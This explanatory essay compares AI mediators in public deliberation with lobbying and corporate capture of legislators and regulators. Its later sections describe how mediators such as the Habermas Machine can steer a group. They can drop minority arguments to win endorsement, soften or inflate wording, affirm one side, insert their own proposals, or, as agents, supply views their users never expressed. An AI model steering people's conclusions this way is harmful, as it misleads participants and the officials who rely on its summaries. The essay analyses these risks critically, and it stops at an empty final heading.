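# AI mediators and the capture of public deliberation, compared with lobbying and corporate capture

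## What a deliberative process is and where AI enters it

A deliberative process is a procedure in which people learn about a public question, exchange reasons and give a considered view for decision makers to act on. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly, whose members are drawn by lot, meet over weeks or months and hand recommendations to a government. Public bodies and researchers have begun to use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in these processes and in ordinary public consultations to ask people questions, summarise their answers and draft statements for a group to adopt. A slant in that work, intended or not, could change a public decision before any legislator sees it. This risk invites comparison with capture, the lasting diversion of a public process from the public's interest towards that of a narrower party, as when an agency comes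 to serve the companies it regulates.

An AI mediator is a model that sits between participants, or between participants and decision makers. It can fill three roles. A facilitator runs a discussion by asking questions, recapping and prompting people to speak. A summariser turns many contributions into a short account for others to read. A drafter writes the group statement, the text that participants receive as their shared position. People filled these roles long before software could, and the same names apply to them.

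In spring 2026, the city of Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg held an assembly with a phone on each table that transcribed the discussion and translated it live, according to DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly*. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) lists Engaged California among the schemes that use AI to sort contributions into themes. That state programme first took up rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that British officials ran more than 50,000 submissions to a review of the water sector through an in-house tool called Consult.

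### Consultations and assemblies

In a public consultation, a public body publishes a proposal with questions and invites anyone to reply in writing, usually without discussion among respondents. Few respondents know what happens to their replies. For *Better consultations, better evidence*, a study for the UK medicines regulator, Colson and Geeson (2017) interviewed eleven civil servants, one contractor and ten people who had answered consultations. Officials read the replies and log each one in a table with a summary of two or three lines; when there are too many, a department may pay a contractor to do this. Most of the officials who lead on a policy then work from the summary without reading all the replies, and the same summary is used for the advice to ministers and the government's published response. If a campaign gets its supporters to send identical letters, some teams read the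 letter once and count the copies, but the count has no effect on the policy because officials are looking for evidence, not votes. Twenty-two interviews, most of them related to health, cannot show how every department works, though the civil servants described much the same routine across teams.

Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018*, a department should state how many responses it received, explain how they informed the policy, and publish its own response within twelve weeks or give a reason for the delay. The minister receives a digest of separate opinions. The respondents did not write this digest and have no chance to correct it.

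A citizens' assembly delivers a single position that its members have worked out together. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, studied 289 assemblies, juries and similar panels from 1986 to 2019 for a 2020 report. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide total above 1,000. Assemblies are small, typically 50 to 200 people (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*), and slow. In the OECD's data, full citizens' assemblies averaged almost 19 days of meetings spread over 47 weeks, while the more common citizens' juries took about four days. The recommendations are nearly always advisory.

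### What a language model does with a pile of opinions

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next. When instructed to summarise a set of comments, it builds the summary one fragment at a time, selecting each from several plausible continuations. The same comments can therefore yield different summaries on different runs, and a small change to the instruction can also change the summary.

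Human summarisers also choose what to include, since any short account of thousands of contributions leaves out nearly everything. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), argues that each act of compression determines what an institution knows. In an invented example from Weinberg, ten thousand people comment on a transit plan, and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might give those 200 a paragraph, fold them into a heading like "community impact", or drop them as two per cent of the total. Any of these summaries could be written without a false sentence. A mediator's choices produce slant if they keep departing from what people said in the same direction. Omissions that fall on different sides at different times lose information without favouring anyone.

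### From the question to the report

The public authority that commissions an assembly, together with the organisers it hires, first chooses the question. This gives them a powerful position, because members can make recommendations only within the question they get. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in their chapter of the OECD report, pass on practitioners' advice to put the trade-offs into the wording, avoid yes-or-no questions, avoid leading people towards a conclusion already reached, and try the text on an outsider. Language models do little here so far. They can sort suggestions from the public into topics for officials to pick from, and tools such as Frankly's Agenda Builder help facilitators draft the smaller questions that structure a session.

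Organisers choose participants by lottery. In the usual two-stage version, which accounts for 59 per cent of the OECD's cases, they send out thousands of invitations, then draw again among the volunteers to match the population by age, gender, place and some marker of income or education. The Esch-sur-Alzette Citizens' Assembly invited 10,000 residents and offered members €750 for the whole commitment. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė credit the lottery with shielding a process from vested interests, which tend to dominate when anyone may turn up. The lottery doesn't require a language model, but some researchers propose "agents" that learn a person's stated preferences and then deliberate in that person's place. Chwalisz and colleagues reject this idea because the person never does the thinking.

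Participants next learn about the topic from experts and reading that an independent team selects. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė call settling the final line-up of speakers and priority reading arguably the hardest part of the design. Among the processes with data on learning, 79 per cent had experts attend, but only 35 per cent let participants request speakers or information themselves. The Irish assembly on abortion received 13,075 written submissions, far more than its members could read, so the organisers circulated a random sample of 300 to all of them. A random sample misses a great deal, but it doesn't systematically favour any view. An AI model could now summarise all 13,075, which would cover more but would also depend on a person's or a model's judgement about what matters. Models already turn long information packs into plain-language briefings or podcasts and shorten the list of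 questions for experts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes giving each participant a private assistant before the group meets, to explain the topic and help them put their own view into words.

Human facilitators run the discussion. They encourage quiet participants, restrain talkative ones and keep their own opinions to themselves, and Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė want them at arm's length from the authority that pays for the event. Online, automated moderators have taken over some of this work. Stanford's platform gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time and prompts people who have been silent. Other software leaves the human in charge and privately points out who has not yet spoken. In Japan, assembly members have used a tool called Cartographer, which questions each of them alone after an expert's talk and shows the answers on a screen at their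 table before the group discussion begins. Chwalisz and colleagues quote one of its developers, Shutaro Aoyama, who concedes that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries shape what people think, and that being open about the tool does not remove this effect.

During a deliberation, somebody has to keep track of where the group stands, and afterwards somebody has to summarise the discussion for members, officials and the public. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes this as an essential and costly part of the work. It can take many hours of sorting notes into themes. Enríquez and colleagues expect models to replace the teams who would otherwise read, categorise and distil thousands of contributions, because each additional participant then requires only some extra computing. At Esch, 40 members deliberated in seven languages, and at the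 end of the day each received a machine summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. They could dispute it at the next session, which respondents to a written consultation cannot do. Practitioners disagree about whether even this is wise. One facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that clustering ideas into themes is "the heart of the process" and that handing it over produces a worse result.

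The group then has to put its recommendations in writing. A common rule of thumb is that about 80 per cent of members must be able to live with a recommendation, and some assemblies attach a minority report for proposals that fell short. Who writes the text varies. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that citizens often write the proposals themselves and nobody edits them. But the secretariat of the 2016–2018 Irish assembly wrote its report with input from members and sent it back to them for approval, and legal experts helped the French climate convention of 2019–20 draft proposals that could go straight to parliament. AI can now draft the text too. The Habermas Machine, a research system, composes candidate group statements from participants' separately written opinions, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that a human facilitator could edit such drafts before anyone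 in the group sees them.

Finally, the recommendations go to the decision makers. The final report of the Esch-sur-Alzette Citizens' Assembly, for example, ends by handing over to the city, which then reviews the recommendations and responds. Authorities need not accept an assembly's proposals, but good practice requires them to respond and give reasons. The OECD could trace the outcome in 55 of 289 cases. Public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of those 55 cases and none in 11 per cent. The sample is small, and the traceable cases may well be the successful ones. Still, wording that survives into an assembly's report has a fair chance of reaching policy. Weinberg proposes using models to track which proposals a government later adopts. In a consultation, this stage is barely separate from summarising, because the decision maker reads the summary.

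### The framing effect

At most of these stages a mediator chooses how to word facts that nobody disputes. The wording can matter because people may judge the same facts or options differently depending on how they are described, which psychologists call a framing effect. In the standard demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it.

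One group of 152 people read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C. Both groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. Changing the wording from "saved" to "die" cut support for the certain option by 50 percentage points.

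Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. The reference point is everybody dying when outcomes are described as lives saved, and everybody living when they are described as deaths. If value followed a square-root curve, for example, saving 200 lives would be worth about 14 units and saving 600 about 24. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 would then be worth only 8, so people would choose to save 200 for certain. But 400 certain deaths would weigh 20 units, against about 16 for a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, so people would choose the gamble.

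Each student worked alone on a short questionnaire about an imaginary disease and saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent it. An assembly lasts for days, so someone may restate the question the other way round. That should help, but less so if every table is working from the same summary.

### Opinion at the point of formation

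Framing can most influence opinions at the point of formation, meaning views a person has not settled when the mediator acts on them. Chwalisz and colleagues observe that people often arrive at an assembly having given its topic little structured thought. A member with a firm position can check a summary against it and object, but someone still forming one has much less to check the summary against and may take its wording as a description of what they already half believed.

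This also makes it hard to recognise steering, which is when the mediator changes what people conclude. Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so a shift in opinion during an assembly may just mean that the assembly worked. To detect steering, one has to know what the same people would have concluded with a different mediator or with none.

An AI that summarises consultation responses can influence the official who makes the decision, even when the respondents, such as trade associations, settled their own views long ago. The official's view should still be open, since the UK government's *Consultation principles* page (2012, revised in 2018) commits departments to consult only on undecided issues.

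Slant or steering amounts to capture only if it causes a lasting diversion that benefits a narrower party, whether or not that party planned it. A model that loses minority views because of a quirk in its training wrongs the people who hold them, but it may not benefit anyone. In an assembly, the lottery guards against capture only in the choice of members. Organisers control the question, the reading material, the facilitation and often the summary and the draft, and they now buy software to do some of that work. A company or lobby that wanted a particular recommendation would therefore gain little from rigging the draw.

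## How lobbies and companies captured legislators and regulators

Interest groups have seldom needed to choose the members of a legislature or agency to influence its decisions. They give sitting legislators and regulators money, labour, information and social contact, and sometimes influence the public whose views those officials are supposed to heed. Researchers have studied these methods mostly in the United States, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

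### Exchange

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the best-known theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). The paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler and Claire Friedland had earlier studied electricity and found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022). This gave him reason to doubt economists' usual assumption that governments regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly.

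He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, restrict rival products or fix prices, and the industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not admitted any new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

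The bargain lasts because its costs are spread over many people. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 a year for each of 10 million customers, and ten companies split the proceeds equally. Each company gains $1 million a year and can sensibly spend much of that defending the rule. A customer who gave up an afternoon to oppose it would lose more than the dollar at stake.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states with many farm trucks, whose owners wanted higher limits, and in states where railways hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But limits also tended to be higher in states with better highways, as we would expect if legislatures considered only the public interest.

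Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, refined the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a regulator loses political support from consumers as the price rises and gains it from the industry as profit grows. The regulator raises the price, and with it the industry's profit, until one more small increase would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain from the industry. The regulator stops below the price a monopolist would choose, because profit peaks there and a small cut would barely reduce it but would still please consumers. The industry therefore gets only part of what it wants.

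Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman as accepting that capture fits trucking and occupational licensing but does not easily fit the environmental rules that were multiplying when Stigler wrote. Stigler acknowledged that a government may impose regulation on an unwilling industry.

It is hard to establish whether money buys anything from legislators, because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* avoided this problem with a field experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told randomly selected offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers were available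 three to four times as often when the office knew the visitors were donors. The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to take part in 12.5 per cent of cases when the office knew about the donations and 2.4 per cent when it did not.

Offices were chosen at random to hear about the donations, so the label is the most likely cause of the gap, though the percentages rest on a handful of meetings. Writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, the two researchers stress that these were ordinary donors and that big donors presumably get access even more easily. Access doesn't guarantee votes, however. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and roll-call votes in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three out of four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes away from the donors' position.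 Other researchers sent freedom of information requests to municipalities in five US states and found no advantage for donors.

### Help with the work

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff explain why in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Legislators care about more issues than they and their staff have time to work on. Lobbyists provide free labour, such as research, draft text or a count of likely votes, which is useful only to legislators who share their goals.

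A legislator with 100 staff hours who cares equally about a farm bill and a health bill would give 50 hours to each. If a farm lobby contributes 30 hours of work that only helps the farm bill, the office can put 35 of its own hours into the farm bill and 65 into the health bill, so that each bill gets 65 hours of work instead of 50. The legislator's opinions have not changed. But an issue whose supporters cannot afford to lend staff gets no such help, and across a whole legislature attention shifts towards the causes of groups that can.

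Lobbyists sometimes help write the text of the law. In 2013 Lipton and Protess reported in the *New York Times* that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill to loosen the rules on derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on some other asset. The committee had copied two crucial paragraphs almost word for word from the bank's lobbyists. Congress passed a version of the bill the following year as part of a spending bill.

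State legislators in the US routinely introduce bills that outside groups have written for them. The American Legislative Exchange Council, whose members include state legislators and companies, is one of several groups that circulate model bills for this purpose. In 2019 reporters from *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare the wording of state bills with known models. They found more than 10,000 bills introduced over eight years that were copied almost entirely from models, of which more than 2,100 became law. Matching text cannot show what a legislator would have done without the model. However, Hertel-Fernandez found in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) that the council's models were most successful in states where legislators had little time and few staff, as one would expect if the models save legislators work.

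### Too much information

Regulators depend on companies for facts about factories, drugs or accounts, and a company can slant policy by withholding those facts. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how a company can also slant policy by overloading regulators with information. A US agency that proposes a rule must consider the significant comments it receives, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency overlooked one. The law doesn't limit the length or number of comments. Each extra technical objection therefore takes up the agency's time and creates a possible ground for a lawsuit. Groups with few experts find the file too large to follow and drop out, which leaves the agency's staff talking mainly to the industry.

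Wagner, Barnes and Peters measured the imbalance in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Industry filed roughly four-fifths of the comments, and public-interest groups filed none on about half of the rules. Before the agency published a proposal, when contacts are informal and the content of a rule is still undecided, industry's contacts outnumbered those of public-interest groups by more than a hundred to one. These rules are unusually technical, so the imbalance is probably smaller on subjects that more people can follow.

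The material companies submit may also be poor. *Capturing the consultation process*, a briefing by the public health research group SPECTRUM, describes an analysis of what makers of ultra-processed food told the World Health Organization in its consultations. The companies gave evidence for only about half of their factual claims, and two-thirds of that evidence had industry funding or links. About 5 per cent of the claims drew on independent, peer-reviewed research, which the companies misrepresented. An official with time to check the references would notice these problems, but one relying on a short summary, whether written by a junior colleague or a language model, probably would not.

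### Shared outlook and the terms of debate

Many of the officials who supervised US banks before the 2008 crash shared the industry's faith that markets could police themselves, though few took bribes. James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), suggests that regulators absorb beliefs from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they meet often. These ties matter most when the evidence on a technical question is ambiguous, as it tends to be with new financial products. In 2003 James Gilleran, who ran the agency supervising savings banks, posed for a photograph with bank lobbyists, holding a chainsaw over a stack of regulations. Gilleran was a former banker, and the photograph does not show how he formed his views. Kwak concedes that cultural capture is hard to distinguish from sincere conviction, and he does not measure its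 extent.

In *Who Will Tell the People* (1992), the journalist William Greider described a slower method he called deep lobbying, which takes place years before an issue reaches a legislature. Groups pay for think tanks, research and fellowships that shape how informed people understand the subject. The aim, he wrote, is "to draw boundaries around the public debate". He saw nothing illegitimate in the early contacts themselves. But the way people define a problem often determines which solutions they consider, and lobbying registers generally don't record this work because no bill exists yet.

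Deep lobbying is difficult to measure for the same reason. The best evidence comes from courts. From 1976 to 1999 the Manne Economics Institute, funded by businesses and conservative foundations, taught almost half of all US federal judges an intensive course in economics. Ash, Chen and Naidu, in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2019), compared the same judges' decisions before and after they attended. Afterwards the judges used more economic language, decided economic cases more conservatively and ruled more often against regulatory agencies. The institute filled its places first come, first served, so it is unlikely that the course merely attracted judges who were about to change anyway.

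Whether this was lobbying or education is arguable. Much of the course was standard economics, and knowing some economics may help a judge rule better. A citizens' assembly has the same problem when its organisers pick the speakers, because a sponsor can influence members through accurate teaching if nobody teaches the other side.

### What congressional staff think constituents want

Legislators also act on an impression of public opinion, which their staff largely put together from letters, calls and meetings. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked 101 senior congressional aides in 2016 to estimate what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies: repealing the Affordable Care Act, regulating carbon emissions, requiring background checks for gun sales, raising the minimum wage and spending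 more on infrastructure. They compared these guesses with estimates of actual opinion. To make those estimates, they modelled how answers to a large national survey varied with traits such as age, race and education, then applied the results to the mix of people in each district or state.

The aides badly misjudged their constituents' views. Around nine in ten Americans supported background checks, but 92 per cent of the aides underestimated support in their own area, including every Republican and more than 85 per cent of the Democrats. The average aide thought only a minority of constituents wanted carbon regulation when a majority did. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. In a survey experiment, aides treated a message as more representative of opinion in the district if it came from a company's employees than if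 it came from ordinary constituents.

Only a small fraction of the invited aides took part, and the link with business groups is a correlation. An aide in a conservative office may both meet more business groups and assume that voters are conservative. Aides also projected their own opinions onto constituents, which can happen without any lobbying. Even on a cautious reading, though, people whose job includes passing on public opinion had a consistently slanted view of it, apparently without knowing.

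### Working on participation itself

Interest groups have also tried to influence public participation, which puts citizens' views in front of officials directly. Carolyn Hendriks, in *When the Forum Meets Interest Politics* (2006), studied four citizens' forums in Australia and Germany and found that groups treated them strategically. Some took part because a forum offered publicity, a chance to win public trust or a trial run for their arguments. Others, particularly those that already had good access to ministers, saw more to lose. When New South Wales held a citizens' jury on refundable deposits for drinks containers, beverage and packaging companies withdrew and tried to undermine it. A boycott is effective because a jury that has heard only one side is easy to dismiss.

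An open consultation is easier to interfere with, because anyone can reply and officials often cannot tell who is replying. When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed in 2017 to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster delivery, it received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later judged nearly 18 million of those comments fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

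Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead made up comments under the names of real people who had not agreed. Arbel writes that one contractor copied personal details stolen in a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and three contractors paid $4.4 million to settle. A 19-year-old student also used software to send 7.7 million fake comments in favour of the rules, and investigators never traced the source of a further 1.6 million.

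Legally, the number of comments an agency receives should hardly matter. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, notes that agencies must consider the "relevant matter" in what they receive. A thousand copies of one argument contain no more relevant matter than a single letter. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, therefore calls the alarm about fraudulent comments overwrought and traces it to a misunderstanding of what the comment procedure is for. UK officials told Colson and Geeson much the same about identical campaign letters.

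The broadband campaign's organisers evidently thought a large number of comments would be of some use. Arbel quotes internal documents in which they hoped to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Such cover helps a decision survive criticism even when it changes no official's mind. Sincere comments did not sway the result either. In *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), Ryan Singel isolated some 800,000 comments that looked unique, and the FCC went ahead with the repeal even though 99.7 per cent of them opposed it.

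Someone tried something similar in the United Kingdom with a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping. The Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them, 76 per cent, as the work of bots. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the data did not fit the route a person filling in the form by hand would have followed, and that many responses were duplicates arriving at high frequency from a few internet addresses. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later obtained more detail through a freedom of information request and published their findings in *Tobacco Control*. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), no earlier peer-reviewed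 study had documented bots interfering on this scale with an official consultation on health policy.

Almost all the bots targeted a single proposal, restrictions on disposable vapes. Had the department counted them, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but without them 79.6 per cent were in favour. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study, notes that the department withheld the technical data, so Maani and Gilmore could not check its classification. They do not know who sent the responses, though they think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and point to the tobacco industry's history of mass submissions. The word "AI" comes from the *Guardian*'s coverage; the study describes only bots and automated responses.

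These crude bots ticked boxes but wrote no answers. For the written answers from individuals, the department used software to group similar responses, and at least two officials worked out the theme of each group. The bots would therefore have changed the percentages but not the themes. A sender with a language model could now easily fill in the written answers too, each in different words. A search for duplicates would miss them, and the campaign's arguments would enter the summary.

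The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) describes an Irish consultation on vaping that was meant only for residents of Ireland but was publicised by a US lobbying group with tobacco links. The department collected no identifying information, so it could not pick out fraudulent replies and accepted at face value anyone's claim to live in the country. In Australia, Davey reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (2023) that 26 per cent of individual responses on vaping reforms contained wording from a template supplied by an industry campaign. People who paste in a template may well mean what they send, so templates mislead officials mainly about where the opinion came from and how many people would have voiced it unprompted.

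People can also easily see a plot where none exists. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* makes such an accusation on behalf of a French anti-smoking campaign. In an earlier dispute over an EU consultation on vape taxes, The Critic, a British magazine, replied that 18,480 responses is not many for a tax affecting tens of millions of people, and that 4.6 million had answered an EU consultation on daylight saving time in 2018. The comparison is fair, because a large or one-sided response proves little without technical evidence like the UK health department's.

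### When influence counts as capture

All these cases involve influence, but people tend to call a decision captured when they dislike it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. Someone alleging capture must give a model of the public interest that others can challenge and that policy can be measured against. They must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where special interests make regulation worse but it still does some good.

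The vaping bots fail this test, because policy did not move and nobody has identified the sender. The net neutrality campaign comes closer, because policy moved the industry's way and the documents show intent and action. But the campaign may not have caused the change, since Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman, had voted against the rules in 2015 and announced the plan to repeal them before most of the comments arrived. People also disagree about whether net neutrality serves the public interest. Kwak's cultural capture is hard to fit to the test, because regulators can pick up an industry's outlook without anyone in the industry planning it. For the same reason, an AI mediator whose slant nobody designed would not count as capture under this test, even if one company gained from it year after year.

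Much lobbying does not change policy. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew a random sample of lobbyists' work by asking lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, which avoided the usual bias towards famous scandals. They followed the resulting 98 issues through four years of US federal politics, and policy did not change on roughly six in ten. A side's resources were only weakly linked to its success, partly because rich and poor organisations often fought on the same side.

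These results do not show that money is harmless. Defenders of existing policy usually won, and they needed only to prevent change. The study suggests that existing policy already reflects advantages that wealthy groups won earlier, which four years of observation would miss. Still, lobbyists did fail, especially at getting officials to see an issue in new terms. They try this constantly, but only a handful of the 98 issues were reframed. Opponents were there to answer each attempt, and the officials had usually dealt with the subject for years.

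## How an AI mediator can move a group's conclusion

An AI mediator can affect a group's conclusion at six points. It may choose the question, repeat some contributions, drop others, word what remains, decide which drafts the group votes on, and supply the text from which the next round starts. It can do all of this without writing a false sentence or miscounting a vote. A lobbyist who tries to recast an issue in a legislature usually meets an opponent who answers, but a mediator's text often reaches the group without a competing text, and it may be the only account members get of what the others think.

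### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does most of these jobs in one program, and its designers have documented it unusually well. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The members of a group, usually five, never speak to each other. Each writes privately to the system, which answers all of them with the same text, like a mediator carrying proposals between rooms. One question takes about 15 minutes:

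1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion, 65 words on average, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. The researchers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
3. A smaller model, called the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, judging from that member's own opinion.
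4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's choice.
6. Each member writes a critique of the chosen statement. The first model writes new drafts from the opinions, the chosen statement and the critiques, and the system and the members select among them as before.
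7. The members say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. If more members rank A above B than B above A, then A beats B, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then rates each chain of victories by its narrowest victory, and A finishes ahead of B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. Tessler and colleagues chose this method because nearly identical drafts do not split the vote.

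Members see four of the 64 drafts that the system writes in a round. The system eliminates the other 60 based on a model's guesses at how the members would have voted.

### The question and the contributions

In most of the experiments, the members had no say in the question. Another language model wrote 10,000 questions based on 175 examples from the researchers, who removed unsuitable questions and kept about 5,500. Many were yes-or-no questions, such as "should the National Health Service be privatised?" Someone who thinks the health service's real problem is a shortage of nurses can write that in the opinion box, but the group still has to produce a statement about privatisation. A model that runs a live discussion has more chances to narrow the discussion in this way, because it asks new questions throughout, each of which focuses the group on one part of the subject.

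A facilitator also decides which contributions to bring up again. If three people mention cost and three mention safety, a recap that begins "several of you are worried about cost" turns the discussion to cost. The people who raised safety may conclude that they were outnumbered, even though the facilitator misquoted no one.

Models may also respond to contributions more warmly than a person would. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared an AI with human mediators in private conversations held before a negotiation. The AI's messages contained affirming content 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. People who had talked to the AI then rated the issues in dispute as slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points lower. The researchers suspected that the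 affirmation had hardened people's positions, so they rewrote the AI's instructions to include more challenge. The comparison doesn't prove that affirmation caused the difference, but a facilitator that affirmed the supporters of one option more often than the rest could plausibly leave them less willing to compromise. Researchers have begun to test live facilitators, for example in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), where small groups allocated money to charities.

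Some systems also write the contributions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent usually works from stored notes about its user, but it can interview the user first. Opinions written from notes were more alike (0.745 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning) than opinions written after an interview (0.649). Only 33 opinions came from interviews, though, and users who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same four words, although almost all of them had substantial notes on their users. The agents there were evidently supplying much of the text themselves, and a mediator that summarised it would have reported a consensus that the users had not expressed.

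### What drops out, and how the rest is worded

Five opinions of 65 words come to 325 words. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words, so the model must leave out about 60 per cent of the text, even if it adds nothing. For a group of a thousand, a statement of the same length would keep about one word in 500.

What the system keeps depends on its training, and its designers trained it to win endorsement. Suppose one member of five cares strongly about an argument that two others dislike. A draft that includes the argument will probably fall in the predicted rankings of those two, while a draft that omits it will lose at most one supporter. The system will tend to drop the argument even though no one has decided it is a bad one. Audits of AI summaries have measured how often minority views disappear in this way.

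The same pressure affects how specific the text is. *HABERMOLT*, by Low and colleagues, reports a trade-off between statements that agents recognised as their own and statements that a policymaker could act on. Some people will reject a text that names a responsible body or a deadline, so seeking agreement tends to produce general principles. The paper also tested one model writing consensus statements from the same opinions under different instructions. With a basic instruction, two AI judges scored the statements 1.8 and 1.4 out of 5 for concreteness. An instruction to be specific raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed completely about which version represented people better. The test covered only ten deliberations and had no human raters, but the instruction changed by only a few words, which participants in a real process would probably never see.

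Wording can also change how strongly a point comes across. Suppose a resident writes, "The council lied to us about the flood defences." A mediator could soften this to "some residents felt that communication could have been clearer". It could add balance by writing "while some residents criticised the council, others valued its efforts", which gives one satisfied resident the same weight as forty angry ones. Or it could add urgency by writing "residents demand immediate action on flood defences", though the resident had demanded nothing. Each version draws on something a resident wrote, but each would steer a meeting differently.

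People may like having an AI mediator soften disagreement. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 university students worked through a scripted disagreement with an AI mediator in a group chat. They valued it as neutral and found that it softened disagreement and made it easier to concede. This small, scripted study is weak evidence, but the finding is plausible because human mediators rephrase angry remarks for the same reason. Softening becomes a problem if the mediator softens one side's objections more than the other's, because the side that reads the gentler version has less reason to give way.

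A mediator can also introduce new ideas. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong, describes one recorded session in which a group considered whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement proposed that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. It was a sensible compromise that a good human mediator might have suggested, but the group ended up discussing the mediator's proposal.

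### Who writes the drafts

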